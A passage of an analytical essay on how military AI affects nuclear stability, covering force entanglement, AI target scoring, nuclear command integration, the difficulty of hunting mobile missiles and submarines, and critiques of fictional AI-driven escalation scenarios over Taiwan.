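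**Missiles.** Russia's Iskander system launches short-range ballistic and cruise missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. An image classifier may learn to recognise the launcher almost perfectly, but the warhead is hidden inside the missile. Even with better image recognition, an analyst couldn't tell from the launcher alone whether destroying it would be an ordinary strike on artillery or an attack on a nuclear weapon. The analyst would need other evidence, such as special guards or vehicles that carry warheads, and even that might be ambiguous.

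The United States uses nuclear-capable stealth bombers for conventional strikes on ships. An opponent that tracks one in flight can't see which weapons it is carrying. Bombers are slower than missiles, so the opponent has more time to find out, and the United States can call them back after takeoff.

Conventional and nuclear forces also share runways, fuel stores and command posts at some bases. American B-2 bombers, for instance, fly both kinds of mission from one home base in Missouri, so a conventional attack on its runway would also weaken US nuclear forces.

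The closest thing to a real test came in June 2025, when Ukrainian drones attacked bombers at airfields across Russia. Wan, in *Multi-Domain Escalation Risk*, writes that the attack damaged more than 40 strategic bombers, which is close to Ukraine's claim, but American officials estimated about half that. Ukraine had a clear conventional reason to destroy the bombers, because Russia had used such aircraft to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, but they were also part of Russia's nuclear forces. Wan warns that the outcome could have been catastrophic if Moscow had seen the operation as a deliberate Western attempt to undermine those forces.

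Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This is some evidence that a state can absorb a strike on entangled forces, at least when the attacker's conventional motive is obvious and the state's submarines and land-based missiles remain untouched. The case is weaker evidence about AI, since Wan describes the drones only as "likely trained by AI" and people chose the targets knowing what they were.

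Entanglement may also protect a state. It might mix its nuclear and conventional forces on purpose, hoping that an enemy will not attack a conventional headquarters for fear of hitting something nuclear. But this deters only an enemy that knows about the overlap and takes it into account. If the nuclear role is secret or missing from the attacker's database, the state has the risks of entanglement without the protection.

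### From a conventional tool to a nuclear problem

AI used in conventional operations can affect nuclear decisions first through the information it gives leaders. AI built to follow ordinary troop movements also picks up activity at bases that hold nuclear weapons, and its reports can reach leaders before anyone has found a second source. The New Republic reports a claim by Rhombus, which sells predictive AI to the US Air Force, that its software helped calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan. The company says it identified activity at Pakistani bases that could have been mistaken for nuclear escalation. Nobody outside the company has publicly confirmed this, but the claim shows how a general intelligence tool can support a nuclear judgement. If the software had wrongly labelled the activity as nuclear escalation, it could have worsened the crisis, depending on how leaders reacted.

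The second way conventional uses of AI can affect nuclear forces is through targeting. States use some tools specifically to find missiles and submarines, but a state can also hit nuclear forces it wasn't trying to find.

Suppose a tool scores targets from 0 to 100, with 40 per cent of the weight on how many units a site connects, 30 per cent on how much its loss would affect enemy air defence, and 30 per cent on how certain its location is. These numbers are invented.

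| Target | Units connected | Effect on air defence | Certainty of location | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command node | 95 | 80 | 90 | 89 |
| Air-defence radar | 60 | 90 | 70 | 72 |
| Fuel depot | 40 | 30 | 90 | 52 |

The command node ranks first. The database correctly lists it as a regional air-defence headquarters but omits that it also relays orders to a brigade of nuclear-armed missiles. A node that passes on nuclear orders needs links to many units, and those links raise its score in the first column. A tool of this kind would therefore tend to favour nodes with a hidden nuclear role.

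Most of the usual checks would miss the problem. The officer who approves the target sees the same incomplete record, and a new satellite image confirms that the site is a command post. A lawyer finds that the site is a valid military target. A second AI tool that uses the same database gives the same answer as the first, which makes everyone more confident without adding evidence.

Comparing the database with information held separately by analysts who study the opponent's nuclear forces would catch this error. The result could go on the restricted target list, which US forces already use for valid targets that they may attack only under special conditions. If the node were on the list, the software could block the recommendation and send it to a senior commander. The software would also have to treat a blank entry as "unknown" instead of "no nuclear role", and hold back every such command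 node until a specialist had filled in the blank.

This check need not take long. If 50 of 1,000 targets were command nodes and a specialist spent 20 minutes on each, the work would take about 17 hours, or less than three hours for a team of six. Reviewing all 1,000 would take one specialist more than 330 hours. Planners could do most of the checking before a war began, but would have to repeat it as the enemy moved its headquarters.

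Minab shows how the check could fail. Someone had noticed the change there, but the note did not reach the targeting staff's database. A list of nuclear-linked sites would be just as useless if the targeting software could not read it. After the strike, according to the Los Angeles Times, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and reasons to disqualify it. That could catch an out-of-date record, but it could find a nuclear role missing from the record only if it had access to the specialists' data. If the opponent has hidden the role from everyone, no search of the records will find it, and commanders would have to rely on a general rule, such as leaving high-level command posts alone early in a war.

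### Should nuclear command join the wider network?

The JADC2 strategy lists the integration of nuclear command as one of its five lines of effort. The public summary covers it in one sentence, which promises integration "where appropriate". Breaking Defense wrote at the time that the summary said almost nothing about how this would happen. Janes had reported that the classified version would contain specifics, so the full plan may be much more detailed than the public summary.

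The main argument for integrating nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) with conventional command networks is resilience. In an interview covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, speaking as the Air Force's senior staff officer for nuclear matters, recalled that the two were completely separate when he was a lieutenant. The Pentagon could then rely on an expensive satellite in a high orbit because no enemy could reach it. That is no longer true, and a wider network would offer other paths for a message if the first one failed. Gebara also expected nuclear command to have much less automation than Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), and always a human in the loop. An Atlantic Council report also favoured integration, but advised more caution for NC3 than for conventional networks, where the Pentagon can put speed and experimentation first.

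The other benefit is that officers can see nuclear and conventional events together. If a warning satellite goes silent during a conventional war, officers who see only the nuclear network may suspect an attack on nuclear warning. If they can also see that the same jammer has just cut off conventional radios across the region, they have reason to think the target was the conventional force. Shared data could also give the people who choose conventional targets information about nuclear-linked sites.

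However, connections that carry useful data can also carry faults and attacks. In November 1979, NORAD's false warning reached other American command posts automatically. In a larger network, a bad software update or an intruder in a conventional system would have more ways to reach nuclear links. Combining sensor data into a single picture can also hide disagreement between independent sensors.

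Integration could also increase entanglement. The Space Development Agency's new satellites are to be the backbone of JADC2, and some will track missiles and could contribute to nuclear warning. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the agency has no public plans to harden them against a nuclear explosion in space. An enemy would have good reasons to attack this network in a conventional war. If the network also carried nuclear warnings or orders, any such attack would be an attack on nuclear command, whatever the enemy intended.

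The risk depends on whether the new links add to the old ones or replace them. A nuclear network that keeps its own hardened links and uses JADC2 only as a backup gains extra paths and can disconnect from JADC2 if something goes wrong. One-way links would let the nuclear side pass warnings to conventional commanders without letting faults in conventional systems spread back. The risk grows if the Pentagon later retires the separate links to save money, because nuclear orders would then depend on a network that an opponent has strong reasons to attack in a conventional war.

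## Could AI make nuclear forces easier to find and destroy?

Besides hitting shared systems by mistake, a state may deliberately hunt for an opponent's nuclear weapons. AI could make missile trucks easier to find and, to a lesser degree, submarines. The published studies give little reason to think AI will soon let anyone destroy all of a large nuclear power's weapons in one attack, but small arsenals are in more danger. A government may also fear such an attack even when nobody could carry it out, and some of its precautions would themselves be dangerous.

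### Why states hide their weapons

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center policy brief by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, lists three ways to preserve a second-strike capability: hardening (reinforced silos and bunkers), concealment (moving and hiding the weapons) and redundancy (having many of them).

Lieber and Press think that accurate missiles have made hardening largely ineffective. They estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 per cent chance now. If misses were independent, one warhead aimed at each of 200 silos would leave about 20 intact on average, and two at each would leave about two. The owner could still fire the missiles before the warheads landed, but would have to decide within minutes.

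That leaves concealment as the main protection for a state that wants time to think. Mobile missiles ride on large trucks, called transporter-erector-launchers, which can leave their garrisons and fire from elsewhere. Missile submarines hide in deep water for weeks.

### The steps of an attack

AI could help an attacker with every step needed to destroy a hidden launcher: detecting it, identifying it, tracking it, striking it and confirming the result.

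Detection means noticing that something is there, usually in far more images than analysts could search unaided. Identification means deciding whether the object is a launcher, an ordinary truck or a decoy, and the people and vehicles around a launcher can reveal it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) points out that mobile missiles need guards in their own vehicles, and that most countries keep the warhead crew separate from the launch crew. All these people have to communicate. Drones, satellites and hacked security cameras can follow the vehicles, and software could combine all this evidence to judge whether the object is a launcher.

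Tracking links separate sightings into a path. When a mobile launcher disappears under trees, a model could estimate where it is likely to come out and point the next satellite there. During the strike, software could send new coordinates to a weapon in flight or enable the weapon to recognise the launcher on its own. Confirmation compares images from before and after the strike, so that the attacker knows whether to fire again.

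Small failures add up along this chain. If each of the first four steps works 99 per cent of the time, the attacker destroys a given launcher only about 96 per cent of the time.

### How many would survive?

Suppose an attacker strikes 100 launchers and has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, independently of the others (these numbers are invented). On average, five launchers survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent.

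| Launchers | Chance of destroying each | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 20 | 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 20 | 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

Raising the odds of destroying each launcher from 95 to 99 per cent greatly increases the chance of destroying all of them, so even a modest gain from AI could matter. But with 99 per cent odds against each of 100 launchers, the attacker has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all, and is still more likely than not to face retaliation. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, it could miss only about one launcher in 2,000. The table also shows how much the size of the force matters. A state with 20 launchers is about as exposed to an attacker with 95 per cent odds against each launcher as a state with 100 is to an attacker with 99 per cent odds.

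Decoys help the defender a great deal, even against AI that can recognise most of them. If a defender has 100 launchers and no decoys, and an attacker fires 100 weapons that each have a 95 per cent chance of destroying their target, about five launchers survive. If the defender adds 100 decoys that the attacker can't tell from launchers, half the weapons go to decoys and about 52 launchers survive. With a classifier that recognises 90 per cent of the launchers and rejects 90 per cent of the decoys, the attacker picks out 90 launchers and 10 decoys, one target for each weapon. Ten launchers survive because the classifier missed them, and four or five more because the weapons failed. AI has cut the number of survivors by almost three-quarters, but almost three times as many survive as without decoys.

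Timing is just as difficult for the attacker. It has to know where every launcher is at the same moment, because the first explosion would alert the remaining crews. If it can locate each of 100 launchers 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will locate them all at once in about one of every 38,000 attempts. At 99 per cent, it would locate them all a little over a third of the time.

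Launchers also move while the weapon is on its way. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres after half an hour. If a nuclear warhead destroys launchers within three kilometres, covering that circle takes at least 100 warheads. If the warheads arrive in ten minutes, about a dozen are enough. Both numbers would be smaller where roads and terrain limit the truck's movement, or if a model could predict its route.

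If the attacker could confirm which launchers survived and strike them again with the same odds, its chance of destroying each launcher would rise from 95 to 99.75 per cent, and its chance of destroying all of them would rise to 78 per cent. This works only if the survivors neither move out of sight nor fire before the second strike.

These figures assume that failures are independent, which is doubtful when the same software looks for every launcher. In the extreme case, the software has a 95 per cent chance of working perfectly and a 5 per cent chance of failing everywhere, perhaps because the defender has introduced a new kind of camouflage. The average number of survivors is still five, but the chance of destroying all 100 launchers rises from 0.6 per cent to 95 per cent, with a 5 per cent chance that all of them survive. Shared errors can therefore make an attack look much more attractive,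 though failure would be much worse. The attacker could not learn the true odds from exercises against its own trucks.

The number of surviving weapons needed to deter an attack is a matter of judgement. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, published by NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute, describes an "optimistic" school, which holds that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly because a small probability of retaliation is frightening enough. Missile defence weakens this argument somewhat, because the surviving missiles have to get through it, and a defence that could never stop 100 missiles might stop one or two.

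### On land

In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, according to the Belfer Center brief. Lieber and Press argue that the United States could now search for such missiles with better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and with computers that get the data to commanders quickly. They still call finding mobile forces "a major challenge".

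Satellites are the obvious tool against a large country with good air defences, where drones might not last long. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, but each one in low orbit soon passes over the horizon, so continuous tracking takes many of them. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) examined a proposed American network of radar satellites and doubted that it could persistently track China's DF-31 launchers if China took fairly simple countermeasures. Li also concluded that the missiles might not survive a nuclear attack because the American arsenal was so large. With enough warheads, an attacker can destroy a launcher without knowing exactly where it is.

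The physicist Thomas MacDonald revisited the question in *Hide and Seek*, his 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT. He designed constellations of radar satellites, simulated how often they would detect launchers, and modelled how the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's position would grow. He found that an attack on a major or a lesser nuclear power would require 50 or more satellites, depending on conditions, at a cost of a few hundred billion dollars. That is more than the Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend on all of NC3 over ten years.

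Cheaper satellites would weaken the objection about cost, but MacDonald also judged, more importantly, that inexpensive or already available countermeasures would defeat the system, so radar satellites were unlikely to upset strategic stability. For instance, a state might jam the radar, deploy decoys or keep its trucks in tunnels between moves.

MacDonald's model covers radar in space, but not what an attacker could do by combining radar with intercepted signals, hacked cameras and photographs. Machine learning would probably help most with that combined search. For example, an escort's phone signals may still reveal a launcher hidden from radar. But each source can also mislead, and the defender can counter them one at a time, such as by having the guards leave their phones behind. The combined search is a reason not to treat MacDonald's conclusion as final, although nobody has publicly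 shown that it can follow a whole force at once.

### At sea

Water blocks light and most radio waves, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Passive sonar picks up the noise of machinery and propellers. Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo, but a submarine can detect the pulse from much further away than the searcher can detect the echo, so it can turn away.

The fullest recent study is *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025), by the undersea warfare specialist Tom Stefanick. It analyses a hypothetical search by ten American attack submarines for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of sea. Stefanick makes the task artificially easy by assuming that each searcher detects everything within 10 kilometres, has no false alarms, already knows which region each target patrols, and meets no resistance.

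At 10 kilometres an hour, ten submarines sweeping strips 20 kilometres wide cover 48,000 square kilometres a day, so one full sweep takes about 63 days. That would find every target if the targets stood still. When they move, some slip into water that the searchers have already covered. The standard formula for such a random search is:

P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/T)

Here P(t) is the chance of having found a given submarine after t days, T is the time for one full sweep, and e is about 2.718. The chance approaches 100 per cent but never reaches it. Stefanick calculates that each submarine has a 95 per cent chance of having been found after about 180 days. The chance of having found all five is about 10 per cent after 60 days and 77 per cent after 180.

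AI might improve these numbers by extending detection range. If better signal processing doubled the range to 20 kilometres, a full sweep would take about 31 days, and the chance of finding all five within 60 days would rise to about 45 per cent. That would be a large gain, but the odds would still be poor for an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power, even with every other assumption in its favour. Searching for American submarines would take about ten times as long, because their patrol areas are roughly ten times as large.

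After finding a submarine, the searcher also has to stay with it until all the others are within reach, or else sink it and alert them. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but only a rough idea of its distance, so the follower must manoeuvre to work out where the target is. This is difficult unless the follower is both faster and quieter than the target. The United States had that advantage in the Cold War and, according to Lieber and Press, at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Stefanick thinks it is very unlikely to regain such an advantage. The US Navy also had only 50 attack submarines in 2022, down from 96 in 1985, and in a war it would want them for many other jobs.

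Underwater drones could make up for the shortage only in very large numbers. Stefanick imagines a relay in which one drone follows the submarine until its energy runs low and then hands over to the next. The handover could happen anywhere, so a drone must always be within reach. If drones can signal each other over 10 kilometres, covering 10 million square kilometres takes about 100,000 of them, plus replacements. The limit is how far they can communicate without giving themselves away, which better navigation software would not change. Doubling that range would still leave the navy needing about 25,000 drones.

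Some writers fear that new sensors will make the ocean "transparent". A submarine leaves traces, including a wake, small changes in temperature and a disturbance in the Earth's magnetic field. Stefanick reports that radar can sometimes detect a submarine's effects on the surface, but he found no evidence that any sensor can reliably search the open ocean for a submarine moving slowly at depth. The magnetic disturbance can be detected only at close range. A classified sensor might do better, though a network large enough to follow whole fleets would be hard to hide.

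Software cannot fully make up for weak signals. A detector sensitive enough to catch a faint submarine also picks up waves, whales and distant ships. Tracking software then joins these false contacts into plausible paths. Once false alarms pass a density that varies by system, the software can lose the real target even with unlimited computing power. Neural networks have performed best when combined with models of ocean physics, but published versions still perform worse as the submarine gets quieter relative to background noise.

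China has more reason than the United States to worry about its submarines being found. Wu (2011), in *Survivability of China's Sea-Based Nuclear Forces*, judged that China's Type 094 submarine was noisy and vulnerable even in shallow water. Later versions are probably quieter, and China can keep them in nearby seas, protected by aircraft, mines and seabed sensors. The longer an American submarine searches these waters, the more likely it is to be found itself. Stefanick concludes that the survival of China's submarines depends partly on how many submarines the United States is willing to commit to trailing them, preferably from when they leave port.

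### Do hiders or finders gain more from AI?

Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that better sensing and computing are steadily making nuclear forces less likely to survive an attack. They expect this trend to hurt weaker countries most, though they accept that states can still deploy forces that would survive. They also conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal, since a smaller arsenal would give an enemy fewer targets to destroy.

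AI could also help forces hide and deceive. Stefanick cites a 2019 essay by two RAND researchers, Edward Geist and Marjory Blumenthal, who suggested that military deception might be AI's "killer app". A model that can generate convincing images or sounds could fake the radio traffic of a nonexistent missile convoy, or give a drone the acoustic signature of a submarine. The searcher wastes time or a weapon on each false target. Stefanick agrees that AI will improve deception but doesn't expect a revolution, because playing a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker already works fairly well.

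He adds that the same technology might favour the defender at sea. A state can leave sensors on the seabed near its own coast for years, recording the usual sounds there while knowing which of its own ships were passing. This gives it good training data, and a searcher far from home has less.

The defender does not always have the advantage. On land, a searcher can use years of peacetime satellite images to learn a missile brigade's habits, while the brigade's crews still have to eat, refuel and talk to headquarters. Deception also has to be consistent, because a decoy that looks real on radar but never receives a fuel delivery may fool the radar but not a searcher who combines data from several sensors.

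A group of scholars tested the claim of erosion in a special issue of the *Journal of Strategic Studies* that included Stefanick's paper. According to the MIT Security Studies Program's *The End of MAD?* (2025), which announced a conference on the papers, the project was prompted by recent research suggesting better prospects for "damage limitation". Damage limitation means destroying or intercepting enough of an enemy's weapons to reduce the harm from its retaliation. In *The end of MAD?*, however, Glaser (2025) summed up the papers on mobile missiles, submarines, command systems and missile defence and described American prospects for damage limitation as "poor and declining".

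The detailed models support Glaser's position on large arsenals. Lieber and Press are persuasive about silos and the general improvement in sensors, but better sensing does not show that an attacker can get every step right against every launcher at once. Their warning is more convincing for small arsenals. SIPRI similarly expects large and varied forces to remain relatively secure, while smaller ones, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable.

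### What would a frightened government do?

A third position, in line with Johnson's emphasis on perceptions, is that the technical answer hardly matters, because a government that thinks its weapons are exposed may act on that belief whether or not it is true. There is some evidence of such fear. The Carnegie Endowment's *Impact on Strategic Stability* (2018) reports that some Chinese strategists agree with some Western scholars that the United States might be able to destroy all of China's nuclear forces in a first strike.

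Fear alone does not make war more likely, however. That depends on what the government does about it.

A state worried about the survival of its nuclear forces could disperse them by sending launchers out of their garrisons and submarines to sea. This makes the force harder to destroy. Routine dispersal in peacetime may calm everyone, but in a crisis it looks like preparation for an attack. Dispersal can also expose weapons to new threats. The Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* (2018) notes that submarine patrols put Chinese nuclear weapons within reach of foreign conventional forces outside China's territory for the first time. Mobile crews may also have to carry warheads already fitted to the missiles, which raises the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

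**A state can build more launchers.** If it has 200 instead of 100, and a 95 per cent chance of losing each, about ten would survive and the chance of losing all of them would fall to about one in 28,000. This restores confidence without requiring faster decisions, but it is expensive and may lead rivals to build more too. China is the leading example. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, expected its deployed arsenal to double from about 350 to 700 warheads within a few years, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. SIPRI thinks worry about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one cause, but nobody can say how much of the increase is due to AI.

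Under a policy of **launch on warning**, a government plans to fire before the enemy's warheads land, so its launchers no longer need to survive an attack. This is the most dangerous of the common responses because a false alarm could start a war. It is also incomplete, since an enemy could sink submarines one by one with torpedoes, and early-warning satellites would have no missile launch to detect.

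Leaders could **delegate authority** by letting commanders launch on their own if contact with the capital fails. Like the Soviet Perimeter system, this addresses the fear of losing the leadership, but it doesn't make mobile missile launchers harder to find. It also means that a broken cable or a jammed radio could leave a frightened officer to decide whether to launch.

A government could also widen the circumstances in which it threatens to use nuclear weapons. SIPRI notes that Russia's 2024 doctrine puts more emphasis on attacks from the air and explicitly includes drones. The Carnegie Endowment's study of submarines warns that better American anti-submarine forces may pressure China to reconsider its promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

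Believing that a rival can find its nuclear forces is therefore enough to make a state change them, but this is not always destabilising, because several of the changes leave the state safer and no quicker to fire. The effect depends largely on when the state starts to worry. Ten years before a crisis, it can add launchers, dig tunnels and practise dispersal. If it becomes convinced during a crisis that a rival's software has found its missiles, it has time only for fast responses, which may include striking first.

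The attacker's beliefs also matter. SIPRI warns that states with tools for finding nuclear forces may feel emboldened to use them against a rival. A commander whose display shows all 100 of the rival's launchers, each with 99 per cent confidence, might not realise that at those odds at least one will probably survive an attack, or that a single flaw in the classifier could have made it show decoys instead.

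## How could military AI turn a conventional war into a nuclear one?

A government may fear for its nuclear forces during a conventional war, even if its enemy does not intend to make the war nuclear. The American political scientist Barry Posen analysed this danger at the end of the Cold War in his book *Inadvertent Escalation*. Johnson took three causes from Posen (the security dilemma, the fog of war and offensive military doctrine) and asked what AI adds to each. His answers are almost entirely theoretical, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, Johnson (2023) acknowledges that his arguments are mostly deductive, drawn from general ideas about how people and states behave.

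### The security dilemma

A security dilemma exists when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe. It is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

Suppose state A sends out surveillance drones to protect its fleet from state B's conventional missiles. The drones can also see the trucks that carry B's nuclear missiles, so B moves the trucks. A notices nuclear launchers leaving their garrisons and starts watching them more closely, which confirms B's fears. Neither government wanted a nuclear confrontation, but each thinks the other started one.

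Johnson expects AI to speed up this spiral, leaving less time to stop it. He also applies the capability/vulnerability paradox, in which an army that fights much better with AI comes to depend on the satellites, data links and computers behind it. Its enemy then has a reason to destroy them early, and the army has a reason to attack before it loses them.

Both of these are changes of degree, since armies depended on radios and satellites long before machine learning, and ambiguous weapons are as old as the dilemma. The invisibility of software from outside is closer to a change in kind. The same drone could look for tanks in the morning and missile launchers in the afternoon, and a rival watching it fly past could not tell which. Rivals can count ships, tanks and warheads, but Singer points out that they have no comparable way to measure each other's military AI. A could still show restraint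 in ways that B can observe, for instance by keeping its drones away from B's missile bases.

### The fog of war

The "fog of war" is the confusion and lack of information that come with any fighting. It can lead to inadvertent escalation by causing leaders to lose control of their own forces, misread the purpose of an enemy's move, or fear a surprise attack. For example, a pilot who has lost contact with headquarters might bomb a nuclear warning radar that his government meant to spare.

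People in a crisis must act on incomplete information. Johnson argues that AI makes this problem worse by adding more information, much of it unreliable. Overloaded leaders rely on mental shortcuts and tend to see what they already expected. AI tools also help outsiders spread false reports of troop movements, or even of a nuclear explosion. Johnson sees this mostly as a change of degree.

One possible exception is the interaction between two sides' AI systems. Cold War commanders studied each other's doctrine and could rehearse against it. Singer expects opposing military AI systems to meet for the first time in a real conflict, because no state will reveal what its systems can do. Commanders would then have little basis for predicting how the systems would react to each other. Nobody has shown that this would lead to escalation, and other outcomes are possible, such as two sets of drones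 failing to find each other.

Johnson partly accepts the objection that better information may calm a crisis. China has fewer advanced warning satellites and radars than the United States or Russia, and he thinks AI could help it tell a conventional attack from a nuclear one and avoid false alarms. He also accepts that software could relieve tired staff of some mental work. But he worries that armed forces will use any time they gain to fight faster.

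Zatsepina replies that the calming uses of AI depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which nuclear rivals rarely have. Her argument is convincing for shared uses, such as checking treaty compliance, but less so for a state's own sensors, since China does not need American trust to filter its own radar data. A bigger difficulty is that accurate information is not always reassuring. A better classifier could confirm that B's launchers were leaving their bases but not why.

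### Offensive doctrine

Armed forces often prefer offensive plans, and a conventional air campaign usually begins with attacks on radars, air defences and command posts. Where these are entangled with nuclear forces, the enemy's leaders may face "use it or lose it" pressure to fire nuclear weapons that might otherwise be destroyed.

Johnson claims that AI makes such campaigns faster and more precise, and makes counterforce attacks look more feasible. Beliefs about AI matter as much as its performance. According to Johnson, Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often because they rely on outdated or inaccurate figures for budgets and plans. He compares this to the "missile gap" of the Cold War. Singer hears a belief today that AI rewards whoever strikes first, and compares it to one from before the First World War. Many Europeans then believed that railways and fast-firing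 artillery favoured the attacker, which encouraged governments to move quickly in 1914, but the technologies turned out to favour the defender.

A simple model shows what could tip a frightened government towards striking first with nuclear weapons. Let F be the cost of striking first, S the cost of being struck first, and N the cost of holding back when no attack was coming. If p is the probability that the enemy is about to attack, holding back has an expected cost of pS + (1 − p)N. Striking first looks cheaper when:

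p > (F − N) ÷ (S − N)

The costs below are invented.

| Case | F | S | N | Striking first looks cheaper if the chance of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 | 100 | 0 | 80% |
| The enemy gets better at finding missiles | 80 | 160 | 0 | 50% |
| Holding back means losing the conventional war | 80 | 100 | 60 | 50% |
| Both | 80 | 160 | 60 | 20% |

Real leaders don't calculate like this, and many would refuse to use nuclear weapons first at almost any probability of attack. But the model helps answer the objection that political stakes drive escalation more than tools do. In a quiet year, when a government puts the chance of attack at well under 1 per cent, it makes no difference whether the threshold for first use is 80 or 50 per cent. The tool matters only after a political conflict has made an attack seem likely, but it can then matter a great deal because its effect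 combines with that of the stakes.

Johnson largely agrees with the objection because he assumes that technology leads to war mainly through politics. He also draws on prospect theory from psychology, which holds that people take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. He therefore expects Chinese leaders who feared losing Taiwan, or North Korean leaders who feared for their regime, to accept dangers they would otherwise avoid. On this view, how much AI adds to the danger of offensive plans depends on what the war is about.

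### Does a nuclear stalemate make smaller wars safe?

Posen's three causes explain how a war might escalate. In the 1960s, the American strategist Glenn Snyder asked why nuclear-armed states would risk a war in the first place. His answer became known as the stability-instability paradox. When both sides can retaliate after any attack, neither dares to start an all-out nuclear war. Each may then feel freer to start a smaller conflict, because it trusts the other not to escalate that far. The British military writer Basil Liddell Hart had made a similar point about the hydrogen bomb in 1954.

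Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare*, contrasts two readings of the paradox. On the "red-line" reading, which he considers dominant, nuclear stalemate limits violence, and states can fight below that limit with a negligible risk of nuclear war. On the "brinkmanship" reading, there is no such limit. States fight or make threats partly because events might get out of control, hoping the danger will make the other side back down. The economist Thomas Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". A government can credibly take steps that might lead to its own destruction, even though it can't credibly threaten to destroy itself on purpose.

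Johnson sides with the brinkmanship reading and calls the cap illusory. He argues that AI leaves less time for deliberation, makes fast-moving battles harder to follow, and creates new kinds of accidents when people and machines fight together. He adds that leaders tend to overrate their control over events, citing earlier research by Alexander George and Richard Smoke, who found that deterrence often failed because an attacker believed it could control the risks.

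Even AI that worked perfectly would not necessarily make nuclear war less likely. Johnson borrows an analogy from Jervis about the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Better brakes do not make the game safer, because the drivers go faster to frighten each other just as much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each crisis carries a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war and that two rivals have ten crises, which makes the total risk about 10 per cent. If AI halves the risk in each crisis but makes leaders confident enough to have thirty, the total rises to 14 per cent. If they have fewer than twenty, the total falls. Johnson's argument therefore depends on how much bolder AI makes leaders, which nobody has measured.

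Past crises do not show which reading is right. Nuclear-armed states have clashed several times without using nuclear weapons, but this is weak evidence for the red-line view, because even if each crisis carried a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war, ten crises would pass without one about 90 per cent of the time. Johnson adds that research on the paradox relies heavily on only two pairs of rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, and India and Pakistan.

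He also raises a point against his own case in the 2023 article. If both sides know that the danger comes partly from machinery that neither controls, a crisis becomes less of a test of will, and a leader could step back with less damage to his reputation.

### What the Taiwan scenarios can show

Johnson illustrates his 2024 argument with two fictional wars over Taiwan. In "the 2030 flash war", China and the United States both have AI tools that advise their leaders on strategy. The crisis begins when a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese autonomous vessel and sinks it.

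| Time | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| 06:30 | The collision |
| 07:15 | Cyber intrusions increase, and China's nuclear missile trucks appear to be moving |
| 07:20 | The American tool recommends a show of force |
| 07:25 | The White House sends an autonomous bomber over the Taiwan Strait |
| 07:40 | The Chinese tool warns of a possible American first strike |
| 07:45 | It recommends a limited conventional attack on US forces in the Pacific |
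| 07:50 | Chinese military leaders approve the attack |
| 07:55 | The American tool recommends a limited nuclear response |

A limited nuclear exchange follows and kills millions. People approve the attacks, but afterwards nobody can fully reconstruct why the tools gave the advice they did.

The other story begins with a Chinese invasion. Chinese drones that have lost contact with their controllers cripple an American aircraft carrier. The Pentagon sends a bomber to attack the naval base on Hainan that houses China's nuclear missile submarines. China attacks US bases in Japan and Guam and explodes a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere off Hawaii, intending it as a signal.

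Stories like these can show that a route to nuclear war is conceivable and what assumptions it needs, but not how likely it is. Johnson says that they are not predictions and that nobody could prove them false. He goes too far when he also says that they support the brinkmanship reading, because he chose the endings himself and can't use them as evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Johnson (2025) retells both stories with important differences, which shows that the same premises can produce quite different wars. The flash war takes 48 hours instead of about an hour and a half, and in the invasion story an American ship's AI fires first after mistaking Chinese reconnaissance drones for an attack.

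Without AI, the flash war would probably stall, because human staffs would need much longer to produce so many assessments and plans. The invasion scenario would be almost unchanged. AI explains the attack on the carrier, but a human crew could have done the same, and the decisive step is a human decision to bomb a base that serves China's nuclear forces, which is an ordinary case of entanglement.

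The flash war also assumes that both countries have put AI advisers into their nuclear command networks, which neither is publicly known to have done. It further assumes that leaders follow the advice, which Singer considers the least plausible part of such scenarios. He argues that political leaders are confident in their own judgement and would neither hand over the most important decision of their lives nor follow a machine against their better judgement. In a democracy, he expects that even proposing to give AI such a role would end a leader's career.

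Singer's objection is strong against the idea of a leader who simply obeys the tool, but weaker when the tool's advice matches what the leader already fears. Singer warns that people under time pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. Many of the most dangerous American options in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 came up in the first days, and officials had time to drop them. In a crisis that lasted 85 minutes, a president could keep full authority and still never hear the argument against the first proposal.

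### Wars that a third party starts

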